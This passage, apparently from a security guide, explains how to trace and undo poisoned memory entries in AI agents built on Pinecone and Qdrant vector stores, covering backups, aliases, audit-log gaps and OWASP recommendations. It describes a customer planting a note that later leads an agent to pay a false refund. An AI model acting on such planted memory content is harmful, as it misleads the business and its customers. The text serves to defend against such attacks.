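Backups need more care because restoring one can undo deletions and permission changes. Pinecone describes a backup as a static copy from which a company can create a new index. If the company makes a backup on 1 March, removes the clerk's access on 10 March and deletes a February note on 12 March, restoring the backup brings back both the note and the clerk's old permission labels. The company therefore needs to keep a separate list of deletions and permission changes and apply it before any agent searches the restored index. If it uses a live permission check, the current permissions are stored outside the index, so it only needs to repeat the deletions.

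Pinecone also offers aliases, stable names that an application uses in place of a namespace's own. The company could build a clean namespace and point the alias to it, and all searches through the alias would switch at once. The old namespace still holds the poisoned note until someone deletes it, and anyone with a project key that allows reading can still read it.

### Tracing a poisoned entry

To find everything a poisoned note affected, the company has to know who wrote it, where its content came from and which later searches returned it. Database logs often lack this information.

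Qdrant can log every request that needs permission, but this is off by default. The log records the time, the operation and the collection, but not which entry changed. By default, it keeps only the seven most recent daily files. If a customer planted a note on 3 March and the agent paid a false refund on 20 March, the record of the write would already be gone. If all agents share one ordinary key, the log can't show which of them made a request. Giving each agent its own signed key solves this because the key can include the agent's name.

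Pinecone offers audit logs only on its Enterprise plan. The events it lists concern organisations, projects, indexes, users and keys, and none covers adding, changing or retrieving individual entries.

The application therefore has to keep its own records, in a log that agents can't edit.

| Event | What to record |
|---|---|
| Write | Entry identifier, time, verified agent and user, source messages, permission labels and a fingerprint of the text |
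| Search | Time, verified agent and user, and identifiers of the entries returned |
| Action | The tool call and the entries in the model's input at the time |
| Deletion or permission change | Who made the change, and the old and new labels |

After the false refund, an administrator could start with the payment and look up which entries were in the model's input. The write records would link the poisoned note to the customer's message, and the search records would show which other conversations had received the note. Qdrant can log a request identifier from the application, which helps match the two sets of records.

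A log can store a fingerprint of a text, such as a cryptographic hash, to show whether the text has changed without keeping another copy of it. A log containing full payslips would need the same protection as the database.

### What OWASP recommends

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, lists vector and embedding weaknesses among the ten main risks for language model applications, as Maheshwar notes. The 2025 edition recommends fine-grained access control in the vector store and strict separation between groups of users. It also recommends accepting data only from verified sources and keeping detailed retrieval logs that nobody can alter. The Qdrant and Pinecone logs don't meet the logging recommendation on their own, because they don't show which entries a search returned.

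OWASP covers memory poisoning in a separate list for AI agents, published in December 2025. It recommends checking new memories before saving them, separating users' sessions and recording where each memory came from. Agents also shouldn't automatically save their own output as trusted memory, since this can reinforce an error or an attack.

The same list recommends snapshots so that a company can return a poisoned memory to an earlier state. If a note was planted on 3 March, only a snapshot from before that date is clean, and restoring it on 20 March would also remove 17 days of legitimate notes. If the company has recorded which notes came from which sources, it can instead delete only the poisoned note and everything derived from it.
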